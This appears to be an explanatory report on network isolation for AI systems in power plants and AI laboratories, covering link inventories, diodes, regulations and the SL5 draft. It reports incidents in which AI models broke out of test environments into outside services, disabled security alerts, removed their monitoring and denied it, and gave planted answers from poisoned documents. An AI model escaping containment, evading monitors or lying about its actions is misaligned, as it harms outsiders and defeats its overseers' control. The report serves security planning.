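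Time signals are another outside input that looks harmless. A server that sets its clock from a public time service has an external connection, and one that uses a satellite receiver depends on a radio signal from outside. The owner can't simply remove the signal, because a wrong clock may cause the server to accept an expired update or reject a valid login.

Telemetry means the usage and fault reports that software sends to its maker. Vendors often turn it on by default, and a fault report from an AI assistant could include part of a user's question or a passage from a confidential manual.

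People tend to notice licence checks only when they fail. According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, CISA recommends finding any recovery procedure that depends on a licensing server. Otherwise a plant might cut its outside links during an attack, rebuild a damaged server, and find that it can't activate the software.

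Package stores are online collections of software components. An engineer who installs one program may download dozens of components without choosing each one, and the network path to the store may stay open long after the installation.

Security teams often add logging and authentication links themselves, so they may think of these links as defences and forget that they are also connections. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its testing agents had found weaknesses in almost all of these services, Business Standard reported. The company could not remove all the connections because it needs some outside access to run and monitor its experiments, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

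The security company Tenable told Help Net Security that small water utilities often run their control equipment through consumer remote-access tools such as TeamViewer and AnyDesk. These programs can open the connection from inside the facility, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections may not stop them, and a scan from outside may not detect them.

Management ports let administrators configure or repair equipment remotely. Many servers have a small second computer for this purpose, with its own network socket. It keeps working when the main machine is off, and firewall software on the main machine does not protect it. The Record reported that CISA has ordered US federal civilian agencies to make management interfaces reachable only from an internal network or to protect them with access controls.

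### The plant assistant's links

In the invented power plant, the drawings show only the historian feed, the support line and the licence check, but the full inventory includes ten more links. For example, inspectors discover the usage reports by recording traffic, but they find a modem that the installers left behind only by walking through the plant. The table gives the direction in which the useful data moves, though many of the links listed as one-way also need to carry replies.

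| Link | Purpose | Direction | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian feed | Supplies plant measurements | Inbound | Control engineers | Control: readings in, nothing back |
| Support line | Lets the vendor repair the software | Two-way | Maintenance manager | Control: open only on request |
| Licence check | Confirms the subscription | Two-way | Purchasing | Replace with an offline licence file |
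| Name lookup | Finds outside servers | Two-way | IT | Replace with a short list on the server |
| Time signal | Sets the clock | Inbound | IT | Replace with the plant's own time server |
| Usage reports | Give the vendor statistics | Outbound | Nobody | Remove |
| Package store | Supplies software updates | Inbound | IT | Replace with files carried in by hand |
| Model store | Supplies new model versions | Inbound | IT | Replace with files carried in by hand |
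| Vendor's document site | Supplies service bulletins | Inbound | Maintenance manager | Replace with files carried in by hand |
| Log copy | Lets a security company watch for intruders | Outbound | Security manager | Control: one permitted destination |
| Staff login | Checks passwords with a cloud service | Two-way | IT | Replace with the plant's own login server |
| Cellular modem | Gave installers a temporary connection | Two-way | Nobody | Remove |
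| Management port | Lets the server's maker diagnose faults | Two-way | IT | Remove the outside route |

According to CISO2CISO, CISA suggests asking whether an exposed system is essential for operations, what business need justifies the exposure, and what security measures could restrict access. The plant can use the answers to remove links it doesn't need, replace those whose service it can get another way, and control the rest.

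The "owner" column is there because somebody must be responsible for each link. Two of the links have no owner, and the plant removes both. The plant needs to have its own login server ready before it cuts the cloud login, or the technicians won't be able to use the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolating a system interrupts its communication with other systems and forces staff to use manual processes, so operators should work through the important dependencies with the other organisations involved.

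All thirteen links except the historian feed are external. After the changes, three external connections remain: the support line, the log copy and the files that staff carry in by hand.

### How much a shorter list helps

A simple calculation gives a sense of what the plant gains. Let *p* be the chance that a given link fails in a year, meaning that an attacker gets in or data gets out through it. The chance that the link survives the year is 1 − *p*. If the links fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them survive is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one fails is:

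1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 2%, an invented figure. With 12 links, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21.5%. With three links, it is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%. The comparison is more useful than either percentage, but it assumes that every link is equally risky. A forgotten modem without a firewall is probably much riskier than a log copy with one permitted destination, so the plant should deal with the modem first.

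The independence assumption is also false, because different links often rely on the same software. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's testers found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression library, that also affected the widely used programs Node.js, Bun and Envoy. An owner with one link built on each of these programs might count three separate risks when a single flaw could affect all three links. Shared suppliers create the same problem. The FBI and EPA noted that similar network setups from third parties may have let the water attackers multiply their successes.

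Shared software could make the 21.5% figure too high. If all 12 links always failed together, and each still had a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be only 2%, but every failure would open all 12 links at once. The chance of all three remaining links failing in the same year would be 0.02^3, or 8 in a million, if they failed independently, and 2% if they always failed together.

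A case in between is more realistic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shared flaw has a 1% chance of opening every link in a given year, and that separate risks bring each link's total to 2%. The chance of at least one failure is about 12.4% with 12 links and 4.0% with three. Cutting links still helps considerably, but the 1% risk from the shared flaw remains until the plant has removed or repaired every link that uses the software.

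CISA advises routing all necessary remote access through a secure, centrally managed gateway. The owner can then install patches and watch traffic in one place, but a flaw in the gateway could expose everything behind it. A gateway is probably still worthwhile for most facilities, because staff are more likely to maintain one gateway they know about than a dozen separate links, some of which nobody is responsible for.

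## Deciding where the AI runs and how completely to isolate it

Many of the links in an inventory exist only because of where the AI runs. An assistant in a vendor's cloud needs an open network connection for every question, while the same assistant on a plant's own server needs outside help mainly for repairs and updates. An owner who can still choose where the AI runs should decide that before spending money on defending links.

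The four main choices are to run the AI outside the facility on exported data, inside it with no connection, inside it with a controlled link, or in an isolated cloud that a provider runs for a government.

### Outside the facility, on exported data

An AI system can't send a false command to a pump if it has no path to the pump. CISA therefore encourages "push-based architectures", in which a plant's control network sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to that network. For example, the database that records the plant's readings could send a file of them to the company's head office every hour. An attacker who took over the AI system would get the files but need another way into the plant. This works only if the connection is one-way, which an ordinary file transfer is not.

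The exported data remains exposed. Temperatures and flow rates usually lose their value quickly, but CISA warns that a model trained on them may retain them for longer. The risk also depends on who runs the outside system. A cloud company based abroad may have to follow its government's directions, even against the plant's interests.

This is often the cheapest choice at first because the plant does not have to buy hardware to run a model. The main drawback is lower-quality answers. A technician whose pump is overheating may get an answer based on readings from an hour ago, and the assistant can't look up a measurement that nobody exported.

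### Inside the facility and offline

GE Vernova's assistant, which runs on a local server at each of two gas plants, is close to this arrangement. Nobody can reach an offline system over a network, and the technicians' questions stay on site. The system also keeps working if the operator disconnects the whole plant from outside networks in a crisis.

An attacker can still get in through an update, a memory stick or a member of staff. The model can also give bad advice without an attacker's involvement.

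The plant has to buy and maintain its own hardware, and when something breaks, the vendor has to send someone. Updates are also slower. CISA notes that AI models may become less accurate when a plant changes its processes, a problem known as drift. Drift matters most for models that predict equipment failures from sensor readings. An assistant that answers from manuals has a simpler version of the problem when its manuals go out of date.

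### Inside the facility, with a controlled link

An owner who wants the AI on site but can't give up every outside service can keep a network link and restrict what passes through it. This keeps most of the protection of an offline system, and the vendor can still fix a fault the same day. But the link exposes whatever it connects to, and so does any flaw in the equipment that restricts it.

OpenAI had a link of this kind before its models broke into Hugging Face. It ran the models' actions on isolated virtual computers and turned off internet access for some tasks. The models still needed to install software, so the company let them reach Artifactory, a third-party package service. According to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan told a conference that the isolation was a software setting on a shared cloud computer, never an air gap, and that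 the models got around it through one overlooked service.

A controlled link also needs attention for as long as it exists. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in the services it had kept, the company installed patches, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors. It has since reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own defences, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A power plant can't do anything similar, but its assistant is probably far less able to break out.

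### In an isolated government cloud

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection, the first known deployment of its kind. The work took 18 months and included rebuilding a supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read the agencies' files but could not learn from them, which kept one office's questions from appearing in another's answers.

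Agencies that share such a cloud can use a large commercial model without each building a data centre. Their staff reach the cloud through the government's own classified networks, and a gap separates those networks from the outside world.

The customers remain exposed to each other and to the provider. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) lists both dangers for shared infrastructure in general. An intruder who controls one customer's area might reach a model in another's, and a cloud engineer might misuse their access or have their credentials stolen.

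Other companies have since entered this market, and Microsoft announced in 2025 that the US government had authorised its OpenAI service for every level of classification. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the US research organisation RAND, proposes a stricter design for data centres that run finished models but do not train them. The design would divide each system into separate parts, connect them through data diodes, and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND believes such centres can be built today with proven technology, although it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most users, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

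### Which rules are binding

Regulations limit some owners' choices. In the United States, a rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2009 (10 CFR 73.54) requires nuclear plant operators to provide "high assurance" that they have protected certain computers and networks against cyberattack. These include the systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Each operator writes a cybersecurity plan and, once the commission approves it, must follow it as a condition of its licence.

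The regulation does not mention AI or require a diode or an air gap. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply, though an operator may propose another. The guide sorts a plant's systems into five security levels, from Level 0, which is open to the public, to Level 4, which has the most protection and holds the safety and security systems. Data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3, and from Level 3 to Level 2. The Purdue model numbers its levels in the opposite order, and its Level 4 is part of the business network, so a vendor who offers a "Level 4" product should say which scale it means.

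The text of the NRC's regulation doesn't require a diode or an air gap between reactor safety systems and outside communication, though plants commonly commit to one or the other in their approved plans. People often confuse the regulation with the guide. According to Computertrends, for example, Vaughan cites the NRC as requiring a diode or an air gap.

Under the guide's levels, an AI model that analyses readings from the safety systems can run at a lower level and receive them over a one-way link. If it ran at Level 4, it could not have a vendor support line. If an operator let a model take part in a safety function, the regulation would also cover the model.

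Other power plants in North America must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The requirements depend on how important a plant is to the grid.

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under the standards, the owner divides a site into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and decides what may pass through each conduit, or path between two zones. The standards also define four security levels for zones. A zone at the first level should withstand casual or accidental misuse, while one at the fourth should withstand skilled, well-funded and highly motivated attackers.

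In the invented plant, the assistant's server would be its own zone, and the historian feed and the support line would be separate conduits. The plant could then protect the historian against stronger attackers without having to protect the assistant to the same level.

CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in OT is also advisory. CISA first advises owners to consider whether they need AI at all, since an established technology may do the job with less risk. In its fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets targets beforehand, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Owners can also use such targets to decide where to run the AI, by checking whether a more isolated version would still meet them. CISA also advises owners to limit AI control of equipment without human involvement and to ensure that any process using AI can revert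 to ordinary automation or manual operation.

In April 2026, CISA followed with guidance on zero trust for OT, which private operators are also free to ignore. Zero trust means that a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the network. The assistant's server would have to prove its identity each time it read from the historian, even though both machines are in the same building. This limits what an intruder can do after getting in, but operators still have to decide where the AI should run.

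### The draft SL5 standard for AI laboratories

No comparable regulation specifies how an AI laboratory must isolate its models. The most detailed proposal comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of that proposal, appeared in March. The name "Security Level 5" comes from a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 for protecting model weights. That scale is unrelated to the four levels of IEC 62443.

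The draft's adversary is one of the world's most capable state hacking organisations, working on a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend several years and up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use access their state has built up over decades. The group mainly has in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Another state would have a strong reason to steal or sabotage that laboratory's AI.

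The laboratory has more to protect than the weights. An attacker could use its research to build a similar model, or train a copy on the model's answers. Someone who could alter the training data might also plant a hidden weakness in the model.

The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is where the laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its models. It has no connection to any external network, but it can cover several sites, including offices in other cities. Encrypted lines join the sites, and each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Every site must meet physical standards based on those for SCIFs.

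This network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines that need direct access to the most sensitive weights. Each enclave stays within a single building and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and digitally signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights out even if the other defences fail. AI models carry out research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider network.

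The two layers are sensible because researchers constantly write new code, which is hard to do if every program needs approval. The draft applies the strictest rule only where the weights are, so researchers can work more freely elsewhere while still cut off from the internet.

It is debatable whether the outer layer is strictly an air gap, because a line between two cities may run through ducts and equipment that the laboratory does not own. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If no one can, the laboratory might have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

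They also ask whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in the outside data that a laboratory needs for training. The answers could change the design. Existing detection methods fail against sophisticated attackers, so the draft requires the laboratory to hold incoming data in a separate area until software and people have checked it. Poor detection is a serious weakness in any isolated AI system that keeps learning from the outside world, because an attack can arrive in the training data.

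The draft also contains no measures specifically for a misaligned model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out, a gap that matters for the 2026 incidents. It treats such a model as a kind of insider. Many defences against spies would hinder the model too, and the group expects to address the threat more directly in later versions.

The draft is voluntary, and laboratories are not expected to adopt all of it now. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, a laboratory could switch to this level within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Its acknowledgements list security chiefs from OpenAI and other companies, but this does not mean they endorse it.

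### The dispute over air-gapping AI models

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls on laboratories to immediately make air-gapping the default for cyber-capable models. By 19 October 2026 it had 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

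InfoCom also describes incidents at two companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had breached another company because of a similar error in testing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of its test environment and copied answers from GitHub. Carelessness at one company cannot fully explain incidents at four developers. The incidents support the claim that software isolation often fails in practice. They are weaker evidence about which models need an air gap, and the signatories do not define how capable a model must be to count as cyber-capable.

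#### Is "air gap" too vague?

OpenAI objected to the term as "underspecified" in 2024. It argued that computers must be managed, which requires access, so a company should concentrate on removing the routes by which attackers get in and data gets out. It preferred "flexible network isolation", in which AI systems can work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks.

The objection has some merit, and the open letter illustrates it. The signatories describe airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet", which is a much weaker condition than NIST's. A server with no internet access could still have a private line to a supplier, like the one that let the Slammer worm into Davis-Besse. But a vague word is a reason to write a better specification, as NIST's definition and the SL5 draft do, rather than to accept more connections.

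#### Do models have to be online to be useful?

OpenAI's stronger argument in 2024 was that nearly all of the benefit to society from model weights comes from using them online. Some valuable secrets, such as the master keys that certify websites, can stay offline permanently because their owners rarely use them, but customers send questions to models all day and researchers need the weights for training.

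This argument is convincing for a model that serves the public, but much less so for one still in training, which has no customers. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in tests that were separate from any public service. Thiergart and colleagues add that as AI takes over more research, more of the value of a laboratory's most advanced models will come from internal work than from customers. Fewer of the models that most need protection would then require public access.

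OpenAI has largely accepted this distinction. On 23 October 2026 it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened the containment of models in training and testing. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them a stored copy of part of the web to practise on. It plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not described those safeguards. OpenAI repeated the policy in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

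This is less of a reversal than it appears. OpenAI already favoured offline operation for its most sensitive work in 2024. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* reports that in 2025 the company introduced offline servers and required approval for internet use, after it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. The earlier measures were meant to prevent theft, and the new ones are also meant to stop the models from getting out.

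OpenAI's system still isn't air-gapped, because the company kept the links it uses to run and monitor its experiments. Its own tests are evidence against keeping them, since the testing agents found flaws in the remaining services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI said in its public statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is consistent with the agents' access, because an agent may reach the internet and still be noticed.

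Detecting a model's outside access is not always enough to stop it promptly. When a model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the security team received an alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer took it up three minutes later. The model carried on for nearly two and a half hours before somebody stopped it, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. Removing the outside connection prevents this access without relying on how quickly people respond. OpenAI could also place its monitoring equipment inside the isolated network, as the SL5 design would, though its staff would then need a secure way to reach it.

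#### Is the burden worth it for one company?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against complete separation in an interview with Fortune. He said it would practically require research teams to live inside the data centres, "in Iowa or anywhere else in the world", according to Clubic's French version. He also doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

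In August, even before it ended live internet access, OpenAI said that stricter research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An anonymous security engineer at the company explained in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. OpenAI has not published a figure for the cost, so outsiders cannot compare it with the benefit.

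Adler's point about location is probably too strong. OpenAI compromises by letting researchers run experiments remotely while the models can access only a stored copy of the web. Under the stricter SL5 design, an office in San Francisco can join the isolated network, so staff don't have to move to Iowa. This would still be expensive, because the office would have to meet the same physical standards as the data centre. It also relies on the long-distance lines, whose security is still unresolved.

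How much isolation helps when only one company adopts it depends on the danger. A company that contains its own models to stop them attacking outsiders gets the full benefit, whatever its competitors do. Hugging Face would have been spared if OpenAI alone had used an air gap. Isolation by one company does less against theft, because a state that can't steal its model may steal a similar one from a competitor. The company keeps its own secrets, but the world gains little. The risk of losing a race also depends on competitors, since a company slowed by isolation may fall behind a less careful one.

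The premise is also becoming outdated. Clubic reports that Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. So two leading companies have accepted part of the burden, though no rule required it. A common standard, like the one the letter's signatories want an international body to write, would further reduce the competitive disadvantage.

#### What about an AI already inside?

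An air gap cannot stop harm that occurs entirely inside the isolated network. Vaughan concludes that operators should not install AI in isolated critical networks. His proposal covers only systems whose takeover could endanger large numbers of people, such as the controls for the electricity grid, water supplies and air traffic. He would remove these systems from the public internet and connect their sites by private lines. He answers the objection that this costs too much by saying that energy companies have so much spare optical fibre along their routes that they rent it out.

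OpenAI's experience shows that AI systems can be dangerous inside their developer's own network. By Vaughan's account, the models that broke into Hugging Face also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. In early October 2026, Clubic reports, two of the company's agents weakened its monitoring during ordinary programming work, without needing the internet to do so. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its monitoring module and then denied having done so. OpenAI found that both agents had taken routine instructions as permission.

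But much of the danger came from these agents' ability to change software. An assistant that can only read documents and answer questions has fewer ways to cause harm, mainly by giving wrong advice that somebody acts on. Industrial equipment has also used machine learning for years for narrow jobs such as spotting a failing part. A complete ban would remove these uses along with the risky ones. CISA's approach is more practical for most plants because it restricts what the AI may control and keeps a manual alternative. But Vaughan's rule is easier to enforce, and it makes sense where a single wrong command could kill people and the AI offers only convenience.

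An owner therefore has to decide both what the AI can connect to outside its isolated environment and what it can do inside. OpenAI now says it should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models, and monitors most of the settings where it uses them.

### Choosing for the plant assistant

The hypothetical plant can start with what the assistant is able to do. The assistant answers technicians' questions and has no tool for sending commands, so it doesn't need to be on the control network. Its server can stay in the building but on the business network, where the historian sends it readings and accepts nothing back. The assistant then works on data exported from the control network, though that data never leaves the site.

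The harder question is whether to keep the vendor's support line. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote support saves the plant six vendor visits a year at $4,000 each, or $24,000. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a breach through the line and *L* the cost of one. The line is worth keeping only if the expected loss is smaller than the saving:

*p* × *L* < $24,000

If the line is always open and *p* is 2%, the break-even point is $24,000 / 0.02, or $1.2 million. A breach that stopped the plant for several days could easily cost more. If the plant opens the line only on request, and this lowers *p* to 0.2%, the break-even point rises to $12 million. The one-way historian feed also helps by lowering *L*, because an intruder on the server could take manuals and readings but not use the feed to reach the controls.

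The real value of *p* is unknown, so the plant should not treat the result as precise. The calculation still shows that the choice between an offline system and a controlled link depends heavily on what the link connects to.

| Placement | Readings available | What an intruder could use | If the plant cuts its outside links | Decision for the invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, in the vendor's cloud | As of the last export | The cloud account, which holds manuals and readings | The assistant stops | Reject, because the plant needs it most in a crisis |
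| Inside and offline | Current | A memory stick, an update or a member of staff | Everything continues | Keep as the fallback, and adopt permanently if a breach could cost more than the break-even figure |
| Inside, with a controlled link | Current | The support line while it is open, or a flaw in the log copy | Answers continue, but remote repairs and outside monitoring stop | Choose, with the support line normally closed |
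| Isolated government cloud | As of the last export | Another customer's area, or the provider's staff | The assistant stops unless the classified network stays up | Unavailable, because the plant has no classified work |

A nuclear plant could decide differently. Its operator would have to examine whether a compromised assistant could harm a safety function, for instance by giving wrong instructions for repairing a safety pump. If it could, the assistant might need protection under the plant's approved cybersecurity plan, and the support line would be much harder to justify.

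## Sending data one way with diodes and read-only feeds

In the hypothetical plant, the data historian should send readings to the maintenance assistant and accept nothing back. The plant could enforce this with a data diode, whose hardware has no return path, or use a read-only account, a software setting that lets the assistant's server request readings but not change anything. The read-only account is cheaper and more flexible, but much weaker against an intruder.

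### What is inside a diode

An ordinary fibre-optic link has a transmitter and a light detector at each end, so light can travel both ways. A data diode has a transmitter on the sending side and only a detector on the receiving side. An intruder who takes over both computers still can't send anything back over the link, because software can't add the missing transmitter.

*Data Diode Security Target*, which specifies a commercial diode for a security evaluation, describes two separate circuit boards with independent power supplies. The sending board's optical module contains only a transmitter. The separate power supplies may also remove a less obvious path, since one computer could in principle signal another by varying the power it draws.

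Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, but the basic hardware is simple. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70. It uses two media converters, which are small boxes that join copper network cable to optical fibre, with electrical tape covering the receiving converter's transmitter. Ethernet devices normally start by agreeing on settings with the device at the other end, which fails if no light arrives, so a splitter sends some of the sending converter's light back to it. This doesn't weaken the diode, because the sender receives only its own signal.

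The tape is fine for an experiment, but anyone could peel it off and plug in a second fibre. A plant should prefer a product whose receiving side has no transmitter.

### Why ordinary transfers fail

Most file transfers use TCP, which needs replies from the receiver. The sender first sends a request to open a connection and waits for a reply. No reply can come back across a diode, so the sender repeats the request a few times and then stops without sending any of the file.

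Some transfers fail even earlier. A computer on a local network usually has to send a request to find out which device holds the destination address, and a diode blocks the reply to that too. Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's details by hand for two of the programs they tested.

Diodes therefore usually rely on UDP, the protocol that carried the Slammer worm, because a UDP sender doesn't wait for replies. But UDP does nothing about missing packets, so other software has to. A common solution is to put a proxy, a computer that handles traffic on behalf of others, on each side. *SINA OneWay H*, a brochure for a diode that carries data into classified networks, describes this arrangement. A typical transfer could work as follows:

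1. The historian sends a file to the first proxy over ordinary TCP, and the proxy returns the replies that the historian expects.
2. The proxy cuts the file into numbered packets and calculates a checksum, a short value that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does.
3. The proxy sends the packets and the checksum through the diode, along with spare copies or repair data.
4. The second proxy puts the packets in order, fills any gaps it can, and calculates the checksum again.
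5. If the two checksums match, the second proxy sends the file to its destination over ordinary TCP.

If the historian records a transfer as successful, the file reached the first proxy but may not have crossed the diode.

The simplest protection against lost packets is to send everything twice, but error-correcting codes usually need less extra data. Suppose two packets contain the numbers 5 and 9, and the sender adds a third containing their sum, 14. If the 9 is lost, the receiver can recover it by subtracting 5 from 14. This takes one extra packet instead of two, though it can repair only one loss. Real codes use more complex arithmetic to repair many losses within a large group of packets.

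### How often a file arrives whole

Suppose the plant sends a 1 GB file in packets that each carry 1,400 bytes. This takes about 714,000 packets. If the link loses one packet in 100,000, about seven will go missing. A single gap spoils the file, so if the losses are independent, the chance that the whole file arrives is:

(1 − 0.00001)^714,000 ≈ 0.0008

That is less than 0.1%. If the sender transmits every packet twice, the receiver misses a packet only when both copies disappear, which has a chance of 0.00001², or one in 10 billion. The chance that the whole file arrives becomes:

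(1 − 0.00001²)^714,000 ≈ 0.9999

If packets are lost independently, sending everything twice raises the success rate from below 0.1% to about 99.99%. In practice, losses tend to come in bursts. In Story and den Besten's Linux tests, 99.99% of the lost packets were lost because the receiving program read them too slowly. Packets piled up in a small area of memory until it overflowed, and the computer then discarded several in a row. In three failed transfers on Macs, the receiver lost between 13 and 80 consecutive packets.

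The table compares independent packet losses with losses in bursts of 50 packets, an invented burst size. The average loss rate is still one packet in 100,000, and the bursts occur independently of each other.

| How losses occur | Each packet sent once | Each packet sent twice in a row | Second copy 100 packets later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.08% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| In bursts of 50 | 87% | 75% | More than 99.99% |

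When losses come in bursts, sending each packet twice in a row is worse than sending it once, because a burst usually destroys both copies and the longer transmission gives bursts twice as many chances to occur. The second copy helps only if it is sent long enough after the first that the same burst is unlikely to destroy both.

Story and den Besten used this result in pydiode, their transfer program. It sends 100 packets, repeats them, and then moves on, so a file still arrives intact if up to 100 packets in a row are lost. No transfer failed in 10,000 attempts at each of four speed settings on Linux and three on Macs, so the true failure rate at a given setting is probably below about 3 in 10,000. Each test file was only 125 MB, an eighth of the size in the calculation. At the fastest Linux setting, sending the second copy increased the average transfer time from 1.21 to 2.35 seconds.

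Error-correcting codes also worked, but only with more repair data than some programs send by default. One program, lidi, delivered 99.29% of files with its default of 2% repair data and all 10,000 files with 50%. A third program, netcat, has no protection against loss and delivered 93.89%.

Slowing the link doesn't always make transfers more reliable. With one poorly designed receiving program, 99.11% of transfers succeeded at a limit of 1 gigabit per second, but only 32.62% at half that speed. Owners should therefore test a diode with their own software at the speed they plan to use. They can't look up reliability data for commercial products because, according to Story and den Besten, vendors don't publish it.

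Copies and codes can't help if the receiving computer is switched off. According to Cogent DataHub, a vendor's documentation for industrial data software, no diode can guarantee zero loss, because the sender gets no sign that the receiver has failed. The receiving side has to detect the problem, for instance with an alarm that goes off when readings stop arriving. The invented plant's assistant should also show the time of the latest reading in every answer, so that a technician doesn't mistake yesterday's temperature for the current one.

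### Pointing the diode outward or inward

A diode protects against different things depending on its direction, and each direction matches an old model of computer security. An outward diode lets data leave the protected network but not enter, so less trusted systems outside can't corrupt the trusted ones inside. This is the protection described by the Biba model. An inward diode lets data enter but not leave, which fits the Bell-LaPadula model: a system inside can't reveal its secrets, even if an attacker controls it.

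An outward diode suits a power plant because it blocks false commands, logins with stolen passwords, and worms from outside. The Slammer worm could not have entered Davis-Besse through one. The US nuclear regulator's guide also describes outward-only data flow for a reactor's most protected systems. But the diode doesn't stop leaks. Malicious software that arrived on a memory stick could copy the plant's network diagrams to the sending proxy, which would pass them on along with the readings. An allowlist on the proxy can reduce this risk by permitting only named measurements in a fixed format. An outward diode also blocks useful traffic, such as software updates and remote repairs, so the plant needs another way to update and repair its systems.

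An inward diode suits a classified site. The *SINA OneWay H* brochure gives the example of moving unclassified material from the internet into a secret network. But harmful material can enter too, such as a document with hidden instructions that could mislead an AI assistant. The assistant couldn't use the diode to send anything to the attacker, though.

The site has to screen the content of incoming material as well as check its source. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave their offline assistant documents that carried a valid digital signature but contained false passages. The assistant had previously answered 30 questions correctly, but with the altered documents it got all 30 wrong. In 14 cases it gave the exact answer the researchers had planted.

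Both models assume that the diode is the only path. A forgotten modem or a second diode pointing the other way would defeat either one. A site might want a second diode to confirm deliveries. For example, *Air-Gapped Network*, a master's thesis by Dave, proposes that the receiving application report whether a file arrived, which requires a return channel. A channel that carries only "received" or "failed" is much safer than an open connection, but the site can no longer claim that data moves in only one direction.

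### Read-only links at two gas power plants

GE Vernova chose read-only links for its assistant at two gas power plants. According to Fu and Gabriel, who work for the company, the assistant helps engineers find out why a turbine tripped (shut down automatically as a protective measure). A controller runs tens of thousands of small logical operations every few tens of milliseconds, and tracing a trip back through them by hand can take hours.

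The assistant's single on-site server reads from the plant's alarm server and historian but can't write to the control system. The assistant gives engineers evidence, and they decide what to do.

The developers tried two more ambitious designs first. In one, an AI model that can interpret images read a 6,979-page printout of the control logic. This took 3.1 hours on four powerful AI chips, and only about half of the connections the model reported were correct. These errors would have affected every later answer. The plant's control engineers then told the team that the plant's design software could export the same information directly, and loading that file took under 10 seconds. Fu and Gabriel conclude that developers should look for an authoritative source before choosing an AI model to extract the data.

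The other early design let a language model plan its own searches. In the deployed version, the software sorts each question into one of eight types and runs a fixed search, and the language model mainly explains the result. The developers compared the two designs on 40 questions, asking each one three times.

| Measure | Model plans the search | Fixed search |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
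| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Overlap in evidence between repeated runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The fixed search is better for this job, since engineers ask a limited range of questions and need the same evidence each time. But the correctness scores are less reliable than the timings, because another language model graded the answers and all the questions concerned signals near one alarm.

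The developers also replayed a real trip from October 2025, which involved a valve that releases air from the turbine's compressor. The assistant traced the alarm back to this rule:

alarm = (A or D) and (not B) and C

A means that the valve's measured position differs from its commanded position. D keeps the alarm on once it has started, while B and C are other conditions in the control logic. The rule shows only the possible causes of the trip. A separate analysis tool found the actual cause in the historian, where the command had dropped from 100 to 40 but the valve had not moved, and its measured position stayed near 97.

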